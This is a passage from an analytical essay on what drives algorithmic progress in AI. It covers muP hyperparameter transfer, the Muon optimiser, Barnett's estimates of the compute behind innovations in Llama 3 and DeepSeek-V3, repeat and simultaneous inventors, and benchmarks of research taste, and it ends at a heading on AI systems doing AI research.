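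The mathematics justified reusing settings only across networks of different widths. Yang and colleagues relied on experiments to show that settings also carry over to deeper networks, longer training runs and larger batches. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, did not carry over. Yang and colleagues also called it a theoretical puzzle that a small network can share a large one's best settings even though it is a much worse model.

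### Does the derivation explain the success?

Many developers adopted µP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open models that used variants, and notes that Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4 and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the µP work. Kosson and colleagues tested µP's central assumption, that weight changes stay lined up with the inputs, and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept learning stable across widths, but only in a form that eventually cancels the scaling µP prescribes. They conclude that µP works mostly as a kind of warm-up, and that a suitable warm-up schedule can largely replace it.

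In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tried all 16 combinations of four differences between µP and the standard set-up. Nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate for the embeddings. With that change alone, a standard network's hyperparameters transferred about as well as they do with µP.

These results resemble the history of batch normalisation, where the method worked but the best-known explanation failed. The derivation of µP held up better because it included the rule for embeddings. Yang and colleagues had explained in advance that a single low learning rate would make the embeddings of wide networks learn too slowly. They were right about this important rule but misjudged how much the other rules would matter over a long training run.

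Measurement did better than derivation in one direct comparison. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes at several learning rates and fitted a formula for the best rate. They also tuned a 2-billion-weight model with µP and transferred its settings to larger models. The fitted rate worked better on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with µP. Tuning the embeddings separately made almost no difference, which appears to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures are more stable because they normalise queries and keys. If so, other inventions have removed some of the need for µP.

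A derivation can also fail when a model has parts that the derivation doesn't cover. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) studied an unusual kind of language model with extra layers that no transfer theory described. It treated these as ordinary hidden layers and applied a later extension of µP, but got the best results with no transfer rules. Some developers now combine the two approaches. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), for example, uses µP to move from small models to large ones and a fitted rule to move from short training runs to long ones.

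### Muon: from a public contest to large models

The optimiser Muon ("Momentum Orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz"), which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, combines a mathematical argument with an unusually public test. Muon makes all the directions in an update roughly equal in strength so that a few don't dominate. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, for example, would all become about 1. The mathematical argument is that if the optimiser limits how much a step can change a layer's output for any input of a given size, an update with equal strengths lowers the loss fastest, at least for small steps.

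Computing this exactly would be slow. The Newton–Schulz method approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which chips do efficiently. The simplest version scales the matrix down, then repeatedly replaces each strength *s* with 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon needs only an approximate result, so it uses a faster variant.

Jordan tested Muon in public speed contests. In the best known, entrants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on web text, using the same eight chips. Muon cut the record time by about a quarter. The contest largely avoids the weak baselines that had made many other optimisers look good, because each entry has to beat a record that others have already worked hard to improve. It has also become a benchmark for other research, and *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers*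 (2026) uses its models to judge a different method.

Success on a small model didn't guarantee success on a large one. According to *MuonAll* (2025), developers had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for different matrices before they could use Muon at scale. With these changes, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a 16-billion-weight model on 5.7 trillion tokens. By 2026, some of the leading open models were trained with Muon. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and cites a report that Muon doubles AdamW's compute efficiency. The retests of optimisers suggest a smaller advantage, at most 1.7-fold.

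Teams still ran their own tests before switching. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of a Portuguese model trained it on about 25 billion tokens with and without Muon, and adopted Muon because training was steadier. *Dion* (2025) warns that Muon's extra arithmetic, in theory only 0.5% for a model the size of the largest Llama 3, would be much higher in practice because existing software repeats work on many chips. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually makes fast early progress but slows down late in training, which the usual arguments for it don't explain. The mathematics gave developers a good reason to try Muon, but they learned its value from the contest and the larger runs.

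### When theory can replace experiments

Theory has been most useful for predicting how a quantity should change with size when the answer depends on adding up many roughly similar numbers. µP is the clearest example, and the argument for dividing attention scores by √*d* is another. In both cases, one could show on paper that a standard choice would fail in a large network. But µP cannot determine the learning rate for the small network, and the theoretical exponents for size and data cannot determine the ratio of 20 tokens per weight. Those numbers depend on the text and the architecture, so researchers have had to measure them.

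µP also didn't do away with trial and error. Yang and colleagues still tried many settings, most of which were no good, but they tried them on a model 168 times smaller. In the *c*/*p* calculation, this lowers *c*, the cost of a test, and leaves *p*, the share of ideas that work, unchanged. Chinchilla's fitted curves lower *c* in much the same way. An armchair insight would raise *p* instead.

Theory rarely replaces even the large experiments. Among the inventions covered so far, nobody used a theory to predict how much compute a new architecture or optimiser would save, or to rank several of them reliably before anyone had trained them. The theory of µP also still lags behind practice. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies when the best learning rate carries over as both width and training length grow, but in networks far simpler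 than a Transformer.

µP still gives the forward-looking claim some support. Adam dates from 2014, and the core of the argument needs only basic probability, so a cleverer person could probably have found the rules several years earlier. There may be other rules of this kind that nobody has derived yet. A much better reasoner who found them could make small experiments more informative about large models, and so speed up progress without being able to tell in advance which ideas will work.

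## The innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3: what each cost to develop

Chinchilla's curves and µP both reduced the compute needed to test an idea. How much that matters depends on how much compute a test usually takes. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (This is not Matthew Barnett, who listed the possible sources of algorithmic progress.) About half took so little compute that a small university group could have tested them, as the armchair-insight model would predict. But published experiments account for only a small part of the leading companies' research spending.

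### How Barnett counted the compute

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. He read the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they built on, and listed the innovations the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. For each innovation, he estimated from the original paper how much compute its inventors had used in total to train their models, including ablations. He also noted the capacity of their hardware in operations per second. A few inventors gave him figures directly.

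The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 processors. Together, those eight chips had about a twelfth of the capacity of one H100, which many companies used for training in 2024. The last column of the table again assumes an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
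|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 12 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 28 hours |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 3 days |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 16 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 8 years |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 12 years |
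| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 30 years |

FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks, so the chip rarely has to wait for its slower memory. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of FLOP to develop. Eight of these give mathematically the same result as an older method but use the hardware better. ZeRO, for example, divides the optimiser's stored numbers among the chips, so that no chip has to hold a full copy. Its inventors could show on paper that this leaves the trained network unchanged, so they didn't need a full training run to check. These eight are the closest things in the catalogue to armchair insights, and they resemble the reordered loops in scikit-learn. They still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, because a method for coordinating hundreds of chips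 has to be tested on hundreds of chips. The tests of ZeRO used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, and those of PTD-P, another way of dividing up the work, used about 480.

### Rising costs and the effect of a cap

The FLOP used to develop the other 27 innovations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the capacity of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue to 2028, innovations outside the negligible group will take a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. Companies used 10 to 100 times as much of each to train the largest models of 2025.

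Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100s would each have ruled out about half of them. He concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks these figures overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap could have designed smaller experiments or run their chips for longer.

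The overall figure hides a change over time. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and a cap at that level would have affected the newer innovations much more than the older ones:

| Year of publication | Innovations in Barnett's catalogue | Number within 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The 2024 projects may have used more compute only because companies had more of it by then, not because recent ideas need it. Some of them were also large tests of older ideas, such as Meta's work on scaling laws for Llama 3. Still, a compute cap that would have allowed nearly all of the earlier research would have stopped all eight 2024 projects in the form they took.

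The result for eight H100s is less reliable, because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The 13 without figures include ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP. Multi-head latent attention is one of those ten, and its experiments would have taken about a year and a half on eight H100s. A limit of eight chips would therefore probably have been more restrictive than the figure of one half suggests.

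### The costs outside the published papers

Barnett's figures support the model best for the older innovations. At $2 an hour for an H100, which Epoch AI gives as a typical price, anyone could now repeat the experiments for AdamW, the Transformer, rotary encoding, SwiGLU or FlashAttention for less than $1,000 each. The Transformer's experiments took about 80 times as much compute as training one AlexNet, and a large company could have afforded that by 2014. So researchers probably lacked the idea for the Transformer, or a reason to believe in it, rather than the compute. A cleverer researcher might have supplied the idea or the reason.

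But Barnett counted only the experiments that inventors reported in successful papers, as he acknowledges. His count excludes their abandoned attempts and the ideas that other people tested but never published. In the *c*/*p* calculation, his figures are estimates of *c*, the compute needed to test one idea, not of *p*, the share of ideas that work. If one idea in fifty works and each takes as much compute to test as the Transformer did, a success takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^19.

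Barnett also left out the earlier research that each innovation built on and most of the later work to confirm it at larger scale. Confirming an innovation can take more compute than developing it. For example, fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in its original paper, and DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check it.

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much is missing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, combining a reported $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The research figure depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares such totals with the cost of the final training runs for released models.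 It includes two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), because both had disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

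The companies spent the remainder on testing ideas, but also on synthetic data, models they never released, and chips that sat idle while somebody fixed a failed job. The share for MiniMax depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model.

Even with generous allowances for this, the published experiments account for very little. Barnett's 27 estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $2 million at $2 per H100-hour. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research and development compute outside its final runs, more than 2,000 times as much. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected total for 2025 at about $9 billion. Spending has kept growing elsewhere too. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, including the cost of serving customers, reached almost $10 billion between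 July and September 2026.

If researchers could recognise good ideas as cheaply as Barnett's figures suggest, companies would have little reason to spend so much on experiments. A defender of the model can reply that companies need these experiments because human researchers are poor at predicting what will work, which leaves open whether a better reasoner could manage with fewer. This is a reasonable defence of the model's claim about future progress, but it means abandoning the claim about past progress.

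Some of the money goes to ideas that fail as models grow, like the innovations that Alex Paino said look good only at small scale. Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, would plausibly have wasted time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Barnett could list the Transformer's experiments as a cheap success because he already knew that the Transformer had worked. A reader of the paper in 2017 could not be sure that it would fare better than the many changes that Google and Tencent later retested without success.

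### Ideas that need large models

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how a group at the University of Chicago tried to sort innovations by how much compute they need before they help. The group called an innovation compute-independent if its benefits appear in small models and continue or grow in larger ones. A compute-dependent innovation does little for small models, or even harms them, and helps only when there is a lot of compute.

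Multi-query attention is a clear example of the second kind. While a Transformer writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, with a separate set for each attention head. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set. This saves a lot of memory, but small models don't run short of memory, so early tests in 2019 showed little benefit. As models grew, memory became a serious constraint, and developers of large models such as Google's PaLM adopted the method.

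Josephson and his colleagues measured how much several innovations improved compute efficiency in a scaled-down version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three compute-independent advances (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training. They estimated that the Transformer itself gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

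Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. This seems too high, since on a logarithmic scale a 3.5-fold gain is about a quarter of a combined 175-fold gain. The group also tested at only one size and relied partly on the literature to decide which innovations were compute-dependent. It measured only pre-training loss and did not study changes to the data.

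The classification of the Transformer as compute-dependent is the most doubtful, and it matters most because the Transformer and methods derived from it made up nearly all the compute-dependent advances the group found. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 4.7-fold advantage for a 2017-style Transformer at only 10^15 FLOP, which would make it compute-independent by Josephson's definition. Most of the Transformer's gain did need scale, but Barnett's catalogue shows that the architecture's inventors first demonstrated its value with eight modest chips.

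Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the related objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He noted that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. Josephson thinks the point is fair but overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. At a leading company, it may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that an outside researcher would miss. Davidson and Josephson could both be right, because researchers may not need a full-size run but do need one large enough for the effect to show, and that size depends on the idea.

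### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek-V3 is a rough test of how far ingenuity can make up for a shortage of chips. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best processors, so it trained the model on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but move data more slowly. The final training run took 2.8 million H800-hours. Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours, eleven times as many, for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

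Much of this saving came from a mixture-of-experts design and from doing some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. DeepSeek also developed multi-head latent attention, which, like multi-query attention, reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. It stores one short, compressed list of numbers for each earlier token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from that list. DeepSeek also invented a way to keep the experts in a mixture-of-experts model about equally busy without adding a penalty to the loss. These ideas suit a company whose chips are short of bandwidth, and the shortage seems to have influenced which ideas DeepSeek looked for. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would turn to problems of this kind.

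DeepSeek still needed experiments. Barnett attributes five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to the company itself, and three of these are among the five entries in his catalogue that used the most compute. The experiments for DeepSeek's five innovations used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, excluding unpublished failures. That is roughly an eighth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates it took to train R1. DeepSeek took the other twelve innovations from other people's published research, so it also used the results of their experiments.

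Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such companies can keep up with rivals that have about ten times as much compute. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A strategy closes the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than its rivals, and it isn't clear that invention does. A shortage of compute may push a company to try riskier ideas, since it loses less when a run fails, but companies with more compute can test more ideas and get more out of those whose gains grow with scale. Richer companies also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in prices.

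A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from Ryan Greenblatt gives a sense of how much extra ingenuity the poorer company would need:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, labour includes work by both people and AI systems, and compute means the compute available for research. A company with a tenth of the compute would need about 6.6 times as much effective labour to progress at the same rate (10^(0.45/0.55)). The exponents are modelling assumptions, and changing them would change the answer a good deal. If they were equal, the company would need ten times as much effective labour.

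Training on the outputs of leading companies' models probably helps poorer companies most. Epoch AI guesses that it can make up for a several-fold difference in compute, but not a tenfold one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, and says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. To the extent that Chinese companies caught up this way, they relied on results inherited from the leaders, so their success is weak evidence of their own ingenuity.

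Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones conflicted during 2026. In April, Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap might actually be widening. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just topped a ranking for autonomous programming tasks. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

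A 3% difference in scores can represent many months of work, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The lag in months is easier to compare with the shortage of compute. Suppose that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, and that two companies always have equally good methods, but one has a tenth of the other's compute. The company with less compute then reaches each level of performance a year after the other, or somewhat sooner if its own compute is also growing. A lag of nine months is therefore about what a tenfold shortage would produce if neither side's researchers were better. This estimate is rough, since the true rate of progress may be several times higher or lower and distillation shortens the lag, but it does not suggest that ingenuity has made up for the missing chips.

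## Repeat inventors and simultaneous inventions: how much depends on the person

Comparing companies can't isolate what an unusually able researcher contributes, because DeepSeek and its American rivals also differ in chips, pay and data. Individual careers allow a more direct test of the third premise, that progress depends on how intelligent the researchers are. Something about a few people or their circumstances probably matters if they keep making major contributions. But if unconnected people keep making the same invention within months of each other, the field would have moved at nearly the same pace without any one of them.

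### Noam Shazeer's record

Noam Shazeer has one of the strongest records in deep learning. In January 2017 he was lead author of a Google paper that made mixture-of-experts layers practical in very large language models. Five months later he was one of eight authors of the Transformer paper. He proposed multi-query attention in November 2019 and tested gated units in the Transformer in February 2020, both as sole author. Many of today's language models use descendants of all four.

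These contributions came from different kinds of thinking. Mixtures of experts date from 1991, when Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton combined several small networks with a gate that weighted their answers. Shazeer and his colleagues made the gate choose only a few experts for each input, and had to find a way to spread the work evenly among experts on many chips. Multi-query attention comes closest to an armchair insight. Anyone can work out on paper that if 16 heads share one set of keys and values, a chip generating text has to read only a sixteenth as many of them. Only the effect on quality needs a training run. Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated units.

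Luck can't explain such a record if everyone in the field had an equal chance. Suppose there were 36 important innovations, as many as in Peter Barnett's catalogue, and each went at random to one of 10,000 researchers. The chance that anybody would get four or more is about one in 17 million. But few people in 2017 had Google's chips and colleagues. If only 100 people were in a position to make these innovations, the chance rises to about 5%. If each innovation also had eight inventors, as the Transformer did, the average member of that group would have about three. Shazeer wrote two of his papers alone, which makes his record harder to explain this way, but it is still much easier to show that he stood out from the whole field than from colleagues with the same advantages.

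### What the salaries measure

Companies evidently value such people highly. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, a start-up Shazeer had co-founded after leaving Google. The deal licensed the start-up's technology and brought Shazeer back. In 2025 Meta tried to build a new research group by hiring from its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Press reports put the package for one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, at about $250 million over four years.

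Most specialists earn far less. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put the cost of the experienced AI researchers they recruited at $119 an hour, or about $240,000 for a full working year. Deitke's reported package is roughly 260 times as much per year.

Pay for top researchers can rise enormously because compute budgets have grown, even if the gap in ability between researchers stays the same. At a company with $9 billion of research compute a year, as Epoch AI projected for OpenAI in 2025, somebody who made that compute 1% more productive would be worth $90 million a year. At a university with $1 million of compute a year, the same person would be worth $10,000. High pay therefore doesn't imply that the best researchers are hundreds of times better than others.

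A company may also pay for what a recruit knows about a rival's unpublished experiments, or because the recruit's colleagues are likely to follow. So the salaries are good evidence that companies think individuals matter, but weak evidence that they matter because of their intelligence.

### Inventions that arrived more than once

Backpropagation is the best-known case of repeated invention. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method for computing slopes in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. Few people noticed until David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, followed in 1986 by the famous paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. The method applies the chain rule of calculus, which was about 300 years old. The cluster in the mid-1980s probably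 had more to do with cheaper computers and renewed interest in neural networks.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model slightly older than the GAN, is a cleaner case. It compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from the code. For each number in the code, one network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the computer draws the number *z* at random from that distribution. A random draw blocks the error signal, because it has no slope with respect to μ or σ. The solution is to draw a random number ε from a fixed distribution and then calculate

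*z* = μ + σ × ε

If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1, *z* is 2.5. Raising μ by 0.1 now raises *z* by 0.1, so gradient descent works as usual. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted a paper with this method on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted essentially the same method 27 days later.

Reasoning models provide a recent example. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5. Both teams had trained a model with rewards for correct final answers, without tree search or value functions. However, both were trying to match OpenAI's o1, so they already knew that something similar could work.

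A simple model shows why such coincidences suggest that prerequisites set the timing. Suppose that once an idea's prerequisites exist, independent groups find it at random, at an average rate of λ groups a year. The expected gap between the first and second discoveries is then 1/λ years, which is also the average delay if the first group had never existed. If λ is 2, that delay is about six months, and the chance that nobody finds the idea within five years of the prerequisites is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Inventions that arrive close together therefore probably became possible only shortly before.

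One short gap is weak evidence about λ. Even if the average gap were five years, about one in 70 would be 27 days or less, and people remember the striking coincidences. There is also a bias in the other direction, because once somebody publishes an idea, other groups lose the chance to discover it independently, so many near-coincidences go unrecorded.

Simultaneous invention is stronger evidence that an idea didn't depend on a particular person than that it didn't depend on intelligence. All five inventors of the VAE were highly able specialists. The field could have done without any one of them, but without anyone of their ability it might have waited much longer for the VAE. Some of the prerequisites are also ideas, which cleverer people might have had earlier.

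The same person can also be both a repeat inventor and a simultaneous one. Kingma invented the Adam optimiser with Jimmy Ba a year after the VAE. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others made independently. Merton argued that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would have made the same discoveries between them. On this view, an exceptional researcher makes many discoveries slightly earlier than others would have, which fits both kinds of evidence better than a lone inventor decades ahead of everyone else.

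### Estimates of how far the best exceed the median

The most obvious explanation for repeat inventors is that they may have better research taste. Forecasters have tried to quantify research taste because it affects how much AI systems could speed up research. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best person there and one where everyone was at the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster in the first, more than the fourfold difference Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. They attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing experiments better, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for everything else.

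Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a leading company with a tenth of its compute would progress at about 40% of its current speed, a 2.5-fold slowdown. Taken literally, this figure and the survey's imply that replacing median researchers with the best ones matters more than a tenfold difference in compute, as the third premise would predict. But neither figure is a measurement. The compute figure began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because leading companies depend more on compute. And "best" covers experience and knowledge of the company's systems as well as intelligence.

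*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast from the same group, the AI Futures Project, defines taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. One of its main parameters is how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one. The model assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much. For a researcher *k* standard deviations above the median, the formula is

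taste = 3.7^(*k*/3.1)

So each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. In 2026 the group's forecasters raised the 3.7 figure to between 4 and 4.35. They acknowledge that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

Even with a fourfold advantage, the best human researchers would be far from armchair insight. If a median researcher's ideas work one time in fifty, and the advantage comes entirely from choosing better ideas, a top researcher's ideas would work about one time in twelve. A large company would save billions of dollars in experiments, but would still run about eleven failed experiments for each success.

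### Tests of taste

Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much experiment compute it saves. They created eight small AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and gave every participant up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret results. The same AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill made little difference. If one participant takes 20 hours to reach a score that took another 40 hours, the first has a compute multiplier of 2 relative to the second.

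Twenty-four human experts took part, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. These attempts needed an estimated 7% of the compute used by OpenAI's o1 to match o1's final results. Good judgement can therefore replace more than nine tenths of the experiments that poor judgement would require, at least on small tasks with quick and reliable scoring. (The best AI system now has a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the human standard.)

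Part of the humans' skill was ordinary good practice. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Researchers can learn this habit without being unusually intelligent. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified the experts' submissions. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a published method. None introduced a new component, so the benchmark tests a different skill from the one needed to invent the Transformer. It also can't establish how far the best researchers exceed the median, because it averaged only three experts per task.

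Other tests compare a researcher's choices with people's opinions. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and human researchers agree with its preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The AI systems reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at matching the ideas.

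Agreement with other researchers is a questionable measure of taste. The experts Wen and colleagues tested mostly agreed with one another about which ideas would work, but they were right only about half the time. A proposal five years ahead of its field would also do badly on a test that scores proposals by how well they match next year's papers.

*rTaste* (2026) instead asks AI systems to propose cheap first experiments, which three language models then assess. Systems set up as a research team did no better on average than a single AI researcher based on the same model. This suggests that adding researchers doesn't make up for poor judgement, although copies of one model probably share blind spots more than human colleagues do.

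### Insight or engineering?

Taste determines how fast research moves only if choosing experiments is the scarce part of the work. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI forecasters, argued about this around the start of 2025 while discussing how much cheap AI programmers would speed up research.

One side held that insight is scarce. Its main advocate argued that progress depends on picking the right method and committing a very large training run to it, and that small experiments are a poor guide to this choice. A new method must also work with everything already in the system. For example, it might need a layer's numbers in one form while an existing speed-up stores them in another, and only somebody who understands the whole system can resolve the conflict. If programming were the bottleneck, rich companies would already have hired enough programmers to remove it. On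 this view, making engineers ten times as productive might at most double the pace of research.

The other side replied that engineering makes up most of the labour. Many people have adequate taste, and companies compete for fast engineers about as eagerly as for scientists. Good engineers also make each experiment cheaper. The argument about hiring fails because no company can hire people who work ten times as fast, around the clock, for almost nothing. Another commenter asked a more precise question: would many unreliable researchers with one good chip each discover more per hour of chip time than a few top researchers sharing tens of thousands of chips?

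The history of the Transformer partly supports both sides. Replacing recurrence was an insight, but the contribution note in "Attention Is All You Need" also credits Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with building new software that greatly improved the results and sped up the team's research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making the coding part of research about 100 times faster would speed up progress only about fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and software engineering as a single skill. The AI Futures Project's model multiplies taste by the rate of experiments. Multiplying them seems the most reasonable of the three approaches, since even a well-chosen experiment produces no results until someone runs it. Doubling taste then helps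 as much as doubling the rate of experiments, whereas better engineering helps less and less as compute runs short.

### Separating ability from experience and position

None of this evidence isolates intelligence, since taste can come from experience as well as from reasoning. Some LessWrong commenters describe taste as something researchers build up through experiments and that becomes less useful as the field moves on. If they are right, a strong researcher who moves to an unfamiliar problem should lose most of their advantage, whereas they should keep most of it if taste is mainly intelligence. The experts in TasteVal all had experience related to their tasks and were paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. A version that randomly assigned people to familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and also tested their general reasoning,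 could.

AI systems allow another comparison, because the same model can think for longer without gaining any experience from training. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 rose with the amount of thinking it did. When they made it keep thinking while it waited for experiments, it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by a further factor of 1.38, although the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can replace experiments, but the model also searched the literature much more widely, which may explain part of the gain.

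One could separate ability from position by studying what happens when a researcher leaves. Economists did this for 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5 to 8%. The loss was noticeable but small enough to suggest that most of a strong group's output doesn't depend on its star. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI laboratories, where researchers often change employers and a move changes both their colleagues and their compute.

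AI companies probably already have the best data. Their records could show who proposed each experiment, how much compute it used and whether the idea still worked at larger scale. Comparing researchers with similar budgets would show how much their success rates differ, and tracking those who change teams would show how much of that difference persists when they move.

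## AI systems that do AI research: adding intelligence directly

Studies of human careers can't separate intelligence from experience. AI systems allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can swap in a stronger model and keep the task, chips and time the same. These models' reasoning ability has risen quickly, which makes them the nearest thing to an experiment on the third premise. If progress follows researchers' intelligence, stronger models should find better training methods in fewer trials, and training efficiency should improve faster as AI does more of the research.

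### How AlphaEvolve searches

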